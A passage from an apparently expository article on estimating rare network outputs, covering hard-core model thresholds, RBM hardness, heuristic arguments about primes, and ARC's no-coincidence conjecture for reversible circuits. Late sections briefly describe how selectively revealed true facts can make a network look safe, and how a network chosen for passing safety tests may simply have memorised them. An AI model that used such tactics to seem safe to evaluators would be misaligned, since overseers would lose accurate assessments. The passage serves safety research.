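Sly's general proof covered only values of $\lambda$ just above $\lambda_c$, and he needed a computer-assisted argument for plain counting at degree 6. Two 2012 papers extended the result to every $\lambda > \lambda_c$: Sly and Sun's *The computational hardness of counting in two-spin models on d-regular graphs*, and Galanis, Štefankovič and Vigoda's *Inapproximability of the Partition Function for the Antiferromagnetic Ising and Hard-Core Models*.

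### At the threshold

None of these results covered $\lambda = \lambda_c$. There the influence factor is exactly 1, but influence still shrinks slowly, roughly as one over the square root of the distance. Chen and colleagues proved that this is enough for Glauber dynamics to mix in polynomial time, though not as fast as below the threshold. *Fine-Grained Complexity Across the Computational Phase Transition* (Ju, Liu and Yin, 2026) gives the current bounds, which for degree 3 put the worst-case mixing time between about $n^{1.5}$ and $n^3$.

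Ju and colleagues also worked out how quickly the difficulty grows beyond that point. If $\lambda = (1+\delta)\lambda_c$ for a small $\delta$, the worst-case mixing time is

$$\exp\!\big(\Theta(n\delta^2/\Delta)\big)$$

times a power of $n$. It stays polynomial as long as $\delta$ is at most of order $\sqrt{\Delta \log n / n}$. For a million vertices of degree 3, that expression is about 0.6%. The easy region therefore extends slightly past the threshold for any finite graph, and the extension disappears as graphs grow.

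Other algorithms can't do much better than this one. If $\delta$ shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$ by any fixed power of $n$, no polynomial-time method works unless NP = RP. A lower bound on the exact running time would need an assumption about how long satisfiability takes, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Without making such an assumption, Ju and colleagues instead proved that, for a range of distances $\delta$, replacing $n\delta^2/\Delta$ in the exponent by a smaller power of it would give an algorithm for satisfiability with a similar speedup, far beyond what the 2026 algorithms achieve.

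The threshold also describes only the worst graphs. *Rapid Mixing on Random Regular Graphs beyond Uniqueness* (2025) proves that on most graphs in which every vertex has exactly $\Delta$ neighbours, Glauber dynamics stays fast up to some constant times $1/\sqrt\Delta$. For comparison, $\lambda_c$ is close to $e/\Delta$. At degree 100, $\lambda_c$ is about $0.028$ and $1/\sqrt\Delta$ is $0.1$, before multiplying by the constant.

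### Problems without a threshold

The Ising model of magnetism gives each vertex a value $x_v$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and each configuration the weight $\exp(\beta \sum x_u x_v)$, where the sum runs over the edges. If $\beta$ is negative, configurations have more weight when more neighbours differ. Like the hard-core model, this antiferromagnetic case has a threshold, at $(\Delta-1)\tanh|\beta| = 1$. At degree 3, approximation becomes NP-hard once $\beta$ falls below about $-0.55$.

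If $\beta$ is positive, neighbours prefer to agree. The tree has a phase transition at the same strength, and Glauber dynamics can take exponentially long beyond it. But Jerrum and Sinclair found an efficient approximation algorithm that works for every positive $\beta$. Sly concludes that slow mixing alone does not imply hardness, and notes that this model's most likely configurations are trivial to find, since all vertices agree in them.

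Jerrum and Sinclair's algorithm uses a different way of writing the sum. Since $x_u x_v$ is always $\pm 1$, each edge contributes a factor $\cosh\beta\,(1 + x_u x_v \tanh\beta)$. Multiplying out and summing over all configurations cancels every term except those whose edges meet each vertex an even number of times. For a triangle, only the empty set of edges and the full triangle remain:

$$Z = 8\cosh^3\!\beta\,\big(1 + \tanh^3\!\beta\big).$$

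When $\beta$ is positive, all terms are positive, and a Markov chain that moves among sets of edges can estimate their sum. When $\beta$ is negative, the triangle's term is negative and nearly cancels the 1 if $|\beta|$ is large. A small error in either term can then be large relative to their sum.

Signs matter even more for permanents. Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda gave an efficient algorithm that approximates the permanent of any matrix with non-negative entries within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. It applies to the grid network described earlier, which outputs 1 when every row and column contains exactly one 1, because the entries of its matrix come from probabilities and so are non-negative. With 30 rows and fair coin flips for all 900 bits, the network outputs 1 with probability $30!/2^{900}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-239}$. The algorithm can approximate this probability efficiently, even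 though sampling would in practice never produce a 1 and exact computation is #P-hard for such networks in general.

With mixed signs, approximation is as hard as exact computation. An estimate within any fixed factor must have the right sign, and signs are enough to recover the exact value. For example, replacing the top left entry of the three-by-three matrix of ones with $t$ makes the permanent $2t + 4$, which changes sign at $t = -2$. Testing the sign at different values of $t$ locates this point, which shows that the constant term is twice the coefficient of $t$. That coefficient is the permanent of the two-by-two matrix of ones, and the same method shows that it equals 2. Setting $t = 1$ then gives the original permanent, $2 + 4 = 6$. The method works for larger matrices, so by Valiant's theorem approximating permanents with mixed signs is #P-hard.

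### Restricted Boltzmann machines

The restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), a well-known neural network, has a partition function. An RBM has a layer of visible units $x$ and a layer of hidden units $h$, with connections only between the layers. If every unit is $\pm 1$ and $A$ is the weight matrix, the probability of a configuration is proportional to $e^{h^{T} A x}$, leaving out constants that bias individual units. RBMs helped start modern deep learning and contributed to Geoffrey Hinton's 2024 Nobel Prize.

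For a fixed $x$, summing over the hidden units is easy, because each contributes a separate factor. The result is $e^{F(x)}$, where

$$F(x) = \sum_j \ln\big(2\cosh (Ax)_j\big).$$

This $F$ is an ordinary feedforward network with one hidden layer. The partition function is the sum of $e^{F(x)}$ over all $2^n$ visible configurations, so computing it amounts to averaging $e^{F(x)}$ over uniformly random inputs.

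That average is extremely hard to approximate in the worst case. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Restricted Boltzmann Machines are Hard to Approximately Evaluate or Simulate*, started from the problem of finding the largest value of $h^T A x$, which Alon and Naor had shown to be NP-hard even to approximate within some fixed factor above 1. Call the largest value $m$. With $n$ units in each layer, $Z$ has $4^n$ terms, so

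$$e^m \le Z \le 4^n e^m.$$

For $n = 100$, $4^n$ is about $e^{139}$. Then $Z$ is at least $e^{10000}$ if $m$ is at least 10,000, and at most $e^{9139}$ if $m$ is at most 9,000. An estimate of $Z$ that is off by a factor of $e^{400}$ would still distinguish these two cases.

It follows that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can estimate the probability an RBM assigns to a given input within a factor of $e^{Kn}$, for any constant $K$. With $n = 100$ and $K = 1$, that factor is about $10^{43}$. The copying trick can't derive a result this strong from ordinary hardness, since it only shows that allowing a constant-factor error doesn't make the problem easier.

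The proof needs weights that can grow faster than the number of units. Small weights can make sampling easy. *A phase transition in sampling from Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Kwon, Qin and colleagues, 2024) studies RBMs with $n$ units per layer, each 0 or 1, and every weight equal to $c/n$. The usual sampler redraws one whole layer at a time given the other. It mixes in about $\log n$ steps if $c$ is above roughly $-5.87$ and exponentially many if $c$ is below that. An earlier general test by Tosh, based on sums of absolute weights, guaranteed fast mixing only for $c$ between $-2$ and $2$.

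The slowdown has the same cause as in the hard-core model. If a fraction $x$ of one layer is active, each unit in the other layer becomes active with probability $1/(1+e^{-cx})$. At $c = -8$, repeating this calculation leaves about 44% of the units active in one layer and 3% in the other, and the sampler can't easily switch which layer is more active. But $Z$ is easy to compute in this family. All units in a layer are interchangeable, so we can group configurations by the number of active visible units and add up $n+1$ terms.

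Signs matter here too. Feng, Guo and Yang (2026), in *Rapid mixing in positively weighted restricted Boltzmann machines*, proved that the layer-by-layer sampler mixes in a number of steps polynomial in $\log n$ when no weight or bias is negative and the non-zero weights stay above a fixed constant, however large the weights are. They describe the negatively weighted case as NP-hard, but the results they cite for this are about general graphs, and an RBM's graph is bipartite.

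Nobody knows an efficient way to approximate the number of independent sets in a bipartite graph, or a proof that approximating it is NP-hard, according to *Computational Thresholds for Balanced and Fixed-Slice Independent Sets in Bipartite Graphs* (2026). Sly's reduction doesn't work here because Max-Cut is trivial on a bipartite graph, where the two sides are already the best division. Many other counting problems are equivalent to this one, and theorists suspect that they form an intermediate class. *Approximating #BIS in $\exp(\widetilde O(n^{1/3}))$ Time* (2026) gives a method that is much faster than brute force but not polynomial. Long and Servedio proved hardness for RBMs with weights of both signs.

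### What a threshold for feedforward networks would need

The hard-core model shows that a problem can be hard in the worst case and still have a large region where every instance is easy. A tester can tell whether an instance is in that region from two numbers, $\lambda$ and $\Delta$. The output can have probability $10^{-13}$ or far less. Nobody has proved anything comparable about output probabilities of feedforward networks or transformers.

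The closest results that use a matrix of weights concern Ising models in which every pair of vertices has its own interaction strength. Glauber dynamics mixes fast whenever the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the matrix differ by less than 1, a condition that is quick to check. Kunisky (*Optimality of Glauber dynamics for general-purpose Ising model sampling*, 2023) gave evidence that no general method samples efficiently when the bound on this difference is raised above 1, based on the difficulty of detecting a faint pattern in a random matrix. Chen and colleagues showed that mixing still takes polynomial time when the difference is exactly 1. Galanis, Štefankovič and Vigoda (*Critical window for approximate counting in dense Ising models*, 2026) then proved that, for $N$ vertices, approximating the partition function is NP-hard once the bound is $1 + N^{-1/2+\varepsilon}$, for any fixed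 $\varepsilon > 0$.

A similar theorem for feedforward networks would need a quantity that a tester can compute from the weights and the input distribution in much less time than it takes to observe the rare output. An efficient algorithm would have to estimate the output probability with a small multiplicative error for every network in which this quantity is below some threshold, including networks designed by an adversary. Trained networks would also have to fall below the threshold for the theorem to be useful in practice.

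Decay of correlation may help locate the boundary between easy and hard estimation for general networks, but the hard-core result doesn't transfer directly. In the hard-core model, the relevant correlations are between input bits among the flagged inputs. Measuring them directly for a general network would require a supply of flagged inputs, which the tester lacks. She can avoid this in the hard-core model because the network only checks pairs of neighbouring bits, so a bound on the number of neighbours limits how far influence can spread. A hash function, by contrast, makes every output bit depend on all the input bits. Transformers also mix information from distant parts of the input, and a single unit may read thousands of values. At $\Delta = 4096$, the hard-core threshold is only about $0.0007$. Correlations between the outputs of random networks are easier to calculate, but no known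 theorem ties them to the hardness of estimation.

An average over the whole network would be a poor choice of quantity, because it would hardly change if a programmer added a few thousand clause units to a network with billions of weights. A maximum, such as the maximum degree in the hard-core model, can't be diluted in this way, but some easy cases fail a test based on it. If one vertex has 50 neighbours and all the others have at most 5, the graph fails the test for plain counting, but we can still approximate its $Z$ by adding the results of two calculations, one with that vertex in the set and one with it out.

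A network above a threshold could still be easy to analyse. Counting independent sets on a tree takes linear time for any $\lambda$, and most random graphs stay easy well past $\lambda_c$. A tester with such a network would know only that the guarantee no longer applied. Knowing this would still be an improvement on current estimators for language models, which return a number whether or not their assumptions hold.

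## Prime numbers: predictions from treating them as random

No theorem like the one for the hard-core model covers general networks, so estimating a rare output without sampling requires guessing how a network's internal quantities are related. The simplest guess is that they are unrelated. Number theorists have made this kind of guess about prime numbers for over a century, and we can check their guesses by counting primes with a computer.

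*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes the method. If we know the probabilities of two events but nothing about how they are related, we presume they are independent and multiply the probabilities to estimate the chance of both. If someone later points out a connection, we revise the estimate. A heuristic argument is one that relies on this presumption but otherwise uses ordinary deduction.

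### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. By the prime number theorem, a number near $n$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln n$, or one in 18 near $10^8$. If "$n$ is prime" and "$n+2$ is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability about $1/\ln^2 n$. Adding this up over all $n$ below $10^8$ gives about 333,500 pairs.

The true count is 440,312, so the estimate is 24% too low. The two events are connected through small primes. If $n$ is an odd prime, $n+2$ is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 works the other way. Both numbers avoid it only if $n$ leaves remainder 2, which has probability $1/3$, while independence would give $(2/3)^2 = 4/9$. In general, an odd prime $p$ multiplies the estimate by

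$$\frac{1 - 2/p}{(1 - 1/p)^2}.$$

The combined correction is 1.5 after accounting for the primes 2 and 3, 1.406 after 5, 1.367 after 7, and 1.3203 over all primes. Multiplying the first estimate by 1.3203 gives 440,368. This is 56 more than the true count, an error of about 0.01%. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published this prediction in 1923.

The same reasoning can fail completely if we miss a connection. Without the correction for small primes, it predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues point out that the uncorrected estimate gives this wrong conclusion a probability of 1, because its probabilities account only for bad luck, not for overlooked structure. Luck is enough to explain the four twin pairs between 10,000 and 10,100, where the corrected model predicts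 1.6, since that should happen about 7% of the time.

The independence assumption can also fail when we apply it to too many primes at once. A number near $10^8$ is prime if no prime up to $10^4$ divides it. Multiplying $(1 - 1/p)$ over all those primes gives a probability of 6.1%, but the true density of primes near $10^8$ is 5.4%. One reason is that having some large prime factors rules out others, since a number below $10^8$ can't have three different prime factors above 500.

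### Equations with too few solutions

Heuristic arguments also apply to Fermat's equation $a^n + b^n = c^n$ in positive whole numbers. Christiano and colleagues treat the $n$-th powers as randomly scattered. For $n = 4$, they get a 2.8% chance that any solution exists, before further corrections. For $n = 3$, the same method gives an expected count of about one solution with $a$ and $b$ up to 100, two up to 10,000, three up to a million, and infinitely many overall, but the equation actually has no solutions.

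Finding no solutions for cubes up to a million had a probability of about 5%, so it could have been chance. But the reason is an identity that turns any solution into a larger one. Every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. This argument is a proof, and mathematicians had it centuries before the general proof of Fermat's last theorem.

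In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that $a^4 + b^4 + c^4 = d^4$ has no positive integer solutions either. The random model predicts infinitely many, spread very thinly, and this time the prediction was right. Noam Elkies found a solution in 1988, and the smallest is $95800^4 + 217519^4 + 414560^4 = 422481^4$.

### Patterns the random model missed

In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 tend to outnumber those that leave remainder 1. Below $10^8$ there are 2,880,950 of the former and 2,880,504 of the latter, and the remainder-3 primes are ahead at over 99% of the values up to that point. Chance could produce such a long lead, since heads leads at least 99% of the time in about 6% of long series of fair coin tosses. But the remainder-3 primes keep regaining the lead at ever larger scales, which fair coin tosses would not explain.

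The reason is that the square of every odd prime leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. If each prime counts as one and each square of a prime as one half, the total splits evenly between the two remainders, apart from fluctuations (higher powers matter much less). The squares account for part of the remainder-1 total, so on average fewer primes leave remainder 1 than remainder 3. At $10^8$ the expected shortfall is half the number of odd primes below $10^4$, or 614, and the actual shortfall is 446. Bernhard Riemann's formula of 1859 already contained this effect for the count of all primes. In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated that the remainder-3 primes lead 99.59% of the time on a logarithmic scale, assuming a strong form of the Riemann hypothesis and a further conjecture about the zeros involved.

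The random model was less misleading than the numerical evidence about the Mertens conjecture. Let $\mu(n)$ be 0 if a square larger than 1 divides $n$. Otherwise, let it be $+1$ if $n$ has an even number of prime factors and $-1$ if it has an odd number. Franz Mertens conjectured in 1897 that the sum $M(x)$ of $\mu(n)$ over all $n \le x$ satisfies $|M(x)| < \sqrt{x}$ for every $x > 1$. If the signs were coin flips, $|M(x)|$ would exceed $\sqrt{x}$ with probability about one in five at any given large $x$. Computers have checked every $x$ up to $10^{16}$ without finding a counterexample, but Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved in 1985 that counterexamples exist, without giving an explicit one.

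The coin-flip model therefore correctly predicted that the conjecture would fail, but it put the first failure far too early. Failures are rare because $M(x)/\sqrt{x}$ behaves like a sum of waves, one for each pair of zeros of Riemann's zeta function. The largest wave has a height of only about 0.18, so many waves must peak at nearly the same place to violate the conjecture.

Harald Cramér's 1936 model includes each number $n$ in a random set with probability $1/\ln n$, independently of the others. In this model, intervals of length $(\ln x)^3$ near a large $x$ almost certainly contain close to $(\ln x)^2$ members of the set. Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that, however far out we go, some intervals of this length contain more primes than the model predicts by a fixed percentage, and others contain fewer by a fixed percentage.

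Small primes are again the reason. Of the six numbers that follow a multiple of 30, only the first has no factor of 2, 3 or 5, while an average stretch of six contains 1.6 such numbers. Maier used the product of many small primes in place of 30. His proof included this explanation, but it came 49 years after the model. Christiano and colleagues note that mathematicians trust Cramér's model only for "global" questions, and decide informally which questions qualify. They also warn against repairing the model by letting people add any true property of the primes, because someone could then make it produce any conclusion.

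Robert Lemke Oliver and Kannan Soundararajan reported another bias in 2016. Among the first hundred million primes, a prime ending in 1 is followed by another ending in 1 only 18.5% of the time, although the four possible last digits are about equally common overall. This is partly because numbers ending in 3, 7 and 9 come up first after a number ending in 1. A simple waiting-time calculation gives about 20%. The same calculation gives 26% for a following prime that ends in 7, but the true figure is 30%. Divisibility by 3 matters here because it makes a pair of primes 6 apart twice as likely as a pair 2 apart. Their paper also explained the whole bias, though without a proof, by deriving it from a strong form of Hardy and Littlewood's prediction.

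"Murmurations" are wave patterns in data on elliptic curves, discovered through a computer search in 2022. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$, and its rank measures how many independent families of fractional solutions it has. For each prime $p$, the number of solutions modulo $p$ differs from its typical value by some amount. Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee, Thomas Oliver and Alexey Pozdnyakov averaged these differences over many curves of the same rank and similar complexity, then plotted the averages against $p$. The plots showed waves, which moved in opposite directions for rank 0 and rank 1. A year later, Nina Zubrilina proved a formula for such waves in modular forms, a much larger family that includes elliptic curves as a small part. Her proof explains the phenomenon but does not fully cover elliptic curves themselves.

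### After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In the random model, the expected number of primes up to $x$ is about $\mathrm{li}(x)$, the integral of $1/\ln t$ up to $x$. The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about where the zeta function equals zero, is equivalent to the claim that this estimate is off by not much more than $\sqrt{x}$. A random set with the same density would have fluctuations of about that size, so the model gives a heuristic argument for the hypothesis, which remains unproven.

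On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that OpenAI had released two proofs of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, in October, and that human experts have since worked through them.

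Alpöge's proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet $L$-functions, which control how primes are distributed among remainders. It does not cover other generalizations (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The table lists the consequences for several predictions of the random model.

| Prediction | Status after the November 2026 proof |
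|---|---|
| $\mathrm{li}(x)$ is off by about $\sqrt{x}$ | Theorem, with an extra factor of $\ln x/8\pi$ |
| $M(x)$ grows hardly faster than $\sqrt{x}$ | Theorem |
| Primes split evenly among the possible remainders, with an error of about $\sqrt{x}$ | Theorem, with extra logarithmic factors |
| Remainder-3 primes lead 99.59% of the time | The lead has a definite long-run distribution, but the figure also needs the conjecture about the zeros |
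| Gaps between primes near $x$ are at most about $\ln^2 x$ | Theorem only for a much larger bound, of order $\sqrt{x}\ln x$ |
| Hardy and Littlewood's count of twin primes | Needs more |
| Biases between consecutive primes | Need more |

At $x = 10^8$, the theorem allows $\mathrm{li}(x)$ to be off by up to 7,330, and the error is 754. The theorem about gaps is much looser relative to the evidence. Near $10^{18}$ it allows gaps of tens of billions. The random model suggests a maximum of around 1,700, and the largest gap below $10^{18}$ is 1,442. Maier's theorem and the disproof of the Mertens conjecture do not depend on the hypothesis.

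Artin's conjecture needs one of the generalizations that the proof doesn't cover. Emil Artin predicted in 1927 that the powers of 2 give every non-zero remainder modulo $p$ for about 37.4% of primes $p$. He multiplied the probabilities of conditions he assumed were independent to get this figure. For some other bases, such as 5, the conditions aren't independent, and Artin added a correction after Derrick and Emma Lehmer's computer counts in the 1950s disagreed with the formula. The correction for base 5 is a factor of $20/19$. Christopher Hooley proved the corrected version in 1967, assuming the Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions.

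It is harder to say whether the new proof explains why the Riemann hypothesis is true. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into three steps: deep results in arithmetic give an upper bound on certain sums over primes, any zero to the right of the critical line would violate that bound, and the symmetry of the zeta function rules out zeros on the left.

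The first step is the difficult one. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide, reduces the key inequality to thirteen hypotheses but does not prove any of them outright. Rubinstein also reports that by 25 November a group at Anthropic had rewritten the Lean proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of its original length. The Lean proof is certain, but for now it is harder to understand than the coin-flip argument.

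### Gowers's principle

Fields medalist Timothy Gowers has asked why mathematicians believe statements they can't prove. Part of his answer is what he calls the no-coincidence principle, which says that every "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics has a reason behind it.

Gowers's example is the decimal expansion of $\pi$. Mathematicians believe that every digit appears equally often in the long run, but no one had proved it when he wrote. The digit 3 appears 100,229 times among the first million decimals. Random digits would give 100,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 300. If the long-run share of 3s were 11%, that would be an outrageous coincidence, so by the principle it would have a reason. The effect would probably already be visible in the first million digits, as about 110,000 threes. Since no such excess appears, Gowers concludes that the digits are probably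 equally common.

The same principle applies to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. DeDeo (2024), in *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons*, notes that computers have confirmed it up to $4 \times 10^{18}$. Under the random model, the expected number of ways to write an even number of that size as such a sum is at least $10^{15}$. If the candidate pairs were independent, the chance that none of them consists of two primes would be around $e^{-10^{15}}$.

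John Conway called statements supported by convincing arguments of this kind "probvious". In one of his examples, an even number $2k$ becomes $3k$, while $4k+1$ becomes $3k+1$ and $4k-1$ becomes $3k-1$. Starting from 8, the sequence goes 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45, 34 and so on. Each step multiplies an even number by $3/2$ and an odd number by about $3/4$. If even and odd numbers are equally common, the sequence grows by about 6% per step on average, so it is probvious that it never returns to 8. Conway thought that some statements like this might be true but have no proof.

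DeDeo considers a weaker version of Gowers's principle, in which the reason has to be a reasonably efficient proof but doesn't have to be illuminating. Suppose that Goldbach's conjecture fails for some thousand-digit number $n$. One could prove this by listing every prime $p$ below $n$ and showing that $n - p$ is not prime. That proof would have more than $10^{995}$ cases, so nobody would accept it as a good reason.

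This version conflicts with what complexity theorists expect. If NP ≠ coNP, many true logical statements have no short proofs, even after adding a few clever axioms. DeDeo concludes that either mathematicians somehow tend to ask about truths with efficient proofs, or the reasons they trust don't always come with such proofs. The primes support the second possibility, since the reason for the biases between consecutive primes is convincing but is not a proof. DeDeo thought there might also be good reasons to believe the Riemann hypothesis without an efficient proof of it, but the 76,000-line version makes it a poor example.

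### Objections, and ARC's reply

Some critics appeal to Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which is that for many simple programs there may be no faster way to learn what they do than to run them. If a program stops after exactly 100 steps, there may be no further explanation of why. The critics think that most mathematical facts are like this and that famous conjectures are exceptions.

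ARC replies that such facts are not outrageous coincidences. Ten bits can pick out one of 1,024 statements. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten should be true without any special reason. A coincidence needs a reason only if its probability is far below $2^{-k}$, where $k$ is the number of bits it takes to state it. The formal conjecture in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* is about reversible circuits, and it uses a property chosen to be far rarer than $2^{-k}$.

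The biases between consecutive primes clearly pass ARC's test. If each pair of last digits were equally likely, about 6.25 million of the first hundred million primes would end in 1 and be followed by another prime ending in 1. The true number is 4.62 million, about 670 standard deviations lower, and stating this takes at most a few hundred bits. The four twin prime pairs between 10,000 and 10,100 clearly fail the test.

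The test also answers an apparent counterexample from DeDeo. In every case checked, $\mathrm{li}(x)$ is larger than the number of primes up to $x$, but Littlewood proved in 1914 that the order reverses infinitely often. (DeDeo states the reversal backwards and gives an outdated bound for where it first happens; Kuok Fai Chao and Roger Plymen showed that a reversal occurs near $1.4 \times 10^{316}$.) DeDeo argues that the exact crossing point is an enormous coincidence without a known reason. But writing down a number of that size takes about 1,050 bits, so it isn't surprising that one such number is the crossing point. The surprising fact is that $\mathrm{li}(x)$ stays larger for so long, and the squares of primes explain most of that.

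Kurt Gödel's speed-up theorem gives a more serious objection. An example is the sentence "this sentence has no proof in system S shorter than a million pages". If S proves only truths, the sentence is true, because a short proof would make it false. S can also prove it, but only in a million pages or more, for example by checking every shorter text. Someone who trusts S can see in a few lines that the sentence is true. So for any fixed system, some truths have short justifications only outside the system. Critics add that a formal language for heuristic arguments would have the same limitation, and that some of the truths affected would look like outrageous coincidences.

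The usual self-reference trick does less damage to heuristic arguments than to proofs. Suppose a checker accepts at least one argument for every true statement in some class, and a critic builds a statement in that class that is true exactly when the checker accepts no argument for it. The statement must be false, so the checker has accepted a bad argument. One such mistake ruins a proof checker, but a checker of heuristic arguments is allowed some mistakes, provided they are rare. This doesn't show that such a checker exists, and an outrageous coincidence without a short reason could still turn up in some other way.

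The selection objection is the hardest to answer with examples from number theory. Mathematicians prefer to study objects they can prove things about. DeDeo suggests that the no-coincidence principle may be self-fulfilling, because people who believe it avoid the areas where it fails. Christiano and colleagues sampled from 105 Wikipedia pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn that they could not control for their own bias, and problems with their own Wikipedia pages are not a random sample of mathematical statements. The failures described here are also subject to selection, since mathematicians are more likely to remember a strange pattern once someone has explained it.

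### From primes to circuits

The record from number theory makes it plausible that surprising regularities have reasons, but it is weak evidence about arbitrary circuits. The Alignment Research Center points out that one can write Goldbach's conjecture as a statement about a family of circuits, so an unexplained coincidence among the primes could count against the general principle. Explaining every known coincidence would not be enough to establish it.

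The presumption of independence works on some circuits. It gave the earlier estimate of $2^{-256}$ for the chance that a random input hashes to a stored value. For SHA-256, a standard hash function, Christiano and colleagues say that any argument that changed this estimate to, for example, $2^{-128}$ would be a major development in cryptanalysis.

But the assumption also fails on very small circuits. In one of their examples, a circuit with three input bits has two AND gates that share an input. Treating all gates as independent gives an output probability of $30/64$, or about 0.47, while the true value is $1/4$. For twin primes, the corrections are known and quickly approach 1: $3/4$ for the prime 3, $15/16$ for 5 and $35/36$ for 7. There is no guarantee that the corrections for a circuit approach 1 in this way, or that anyone knows how to find them.

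A valid correction can make an estimate worse. Suppose we want the sum of three unknown numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$, and our estimate is 0. Someone proves that the first number is $+1$, so we raise the estimate to 1. If the other two are both $-1$, the true sum is $-1$, and our error has grown from 1 to 2. Anyone who can choose which true facts to reveal can usually mislead an estimator in this way. This matters if the advice about a network comes from someone who wants the network to look safe.

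Most of the successes in number theory are also about totals and averages. Maier's theorem is a closer comparison for rare outputs. It shows that Cramér's model, which correctly predicts the overall count of primes, is wrong about certain unusual intervals that hardly affect that count. Similarly, a model of a network could predict its average output well but be wrong about the few inputs that matter for safety.

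ARC's own test limits what the principle implies about a large network. A billion weights of 16 bits each take 16 billion bits to write down. If someone searches all possible settings of these weights for a network that answers ten billion arbitrary yes-or-no questions correctly, the probability of it succeeding by chance is $2^{-10^{10}}$, which is not small enough, compared with 16 billion bits of description, to require an explanation. The network may have memorised the answers. The same holds for a network that someone chose because it passed ten billion yes-or-no safety tests. If it had memorised those answers, passing would be no evidence about any other input.

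## Reversible circuits: the computational no-coincidence conjecture

Gowers's principle is too informal to prove or refute, so in 2023 ARC turned it into a precise statement about reversible circuits. A reversible circuit carries bits along parallel wires. Each gate replaces the bits on a few wires according to a table that never sends two different inputs to the same output. The whole circuit therefore permutes the possible inputs and can run backwards.

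### The statement

Take a reversible circuit $C$ with $3n$ wires. Call an input a hit if its last $n$ bits are all 0 and the last $n$ bits of its output are all 0 too. The circuit has property $P$ (no relation to the class P) if it has no hits. The Alignment Research Center conjectures that there is a polynomial-time verifier $V$, which reads a circuit and an advice string $\pi$ and then accepts or rejects, such that

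- for every circuit with property $P$, some $\pi$ makes $V$ accept, and the length of $\pi$ is polynomial in the size of the circuit;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no $\pi$ makes $V$ accept.

ARC suspects that advice hardly longer than the circuit itself would be enough.

A circuit has property $P$ if no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros. In a typical circuit, about one in $2^n$ of these inputs produces such an output. For $n = 100$, no feasible number of runs on random inputs can distinguish the two kinds of circuit, so $V$ has to examine the gates.

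Each condition is easy to meet alone, with a verifier that always accepts or one that always rejects. A verifier could make progress on both by recognizing circuits in which every gate on the last wire either never changes that wire's bit or always flips it, and the number of flips is odd. In such a circuit, a 0 on the last wire always comes out as a 1, so there are no hits. The advice only has to include which wire it is, and $V$ can check that wire's gates one by one. ARC's example, the circuit that negates every bit, is a special case.

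### How surprising the property is

Suppose a random circuit acts like a random permutation of the $3n$-bit strings. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, and each is a hit with probability $2^{-n}$. If we presume that they are independent, the chance of no hits is

$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n},$$

by the same approximation as for test runs without hits, since $2^{2n} \cdot 2^{-n} = 2^n$. A more exact calculation, which takes into account that a permutation never repeats an output, gives about $e^{-2^n - 1}$.

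Whether this chance is small enough to pass ARC's test for a coincidence depends on how many circuits there are. ARC suggests a concrete distribution that lets us count them. A random circuit has $n^2$ layers. Each layer assigns the $3n$ wires at random to $n$ gates with three wires each, and each gate is one of the $8! = 40{,}320$ permutations of the three-bit strings. The number of possible descriptions is therefore

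$$\big((3n)! \cdot 40320^{\,n}\big)^{n^2}.$$

The last column of the table multiplies this number by $e^{-2^n}$ to give the number of descriptions we should expect to have $P$ by chance.

| $n$ | Gates | Descriptions | Chance of $P$ | Expected lucky descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 512 | $2^{12,900}$ | $2^{-369}$ | $2^{12,500}$ |
| 16 | 4,096 | $2^{114,600}$ | $2^{-94,500}$ | $2^{20,100}$ |
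| 17 | 4,913 | $2^{138,700}$ | $2^{-189,100}$ | $2^{-50,400}$ |
| 20 | 8,000 | $2^{231,200}$ | $2^{-1,512,800}$ | $2^{-1,281,500}$ |

At $n = 16$ there should still be a huge number of lucky descriptions, and at $n = 17$ there should be none. Many descriptions differ only in the order in which they list the gates and wires. If we count those once, about $2^{92,700}$ circuits remain at $n = 16$, which is already too few for us to expect a lucky one. As $n$ grows further, lucky descriptions quickly become even less likely to exist, because the exponent of the chance doubles each time $n$ increases by 1, while the length of a description grows only slightly faster than $n^3$.

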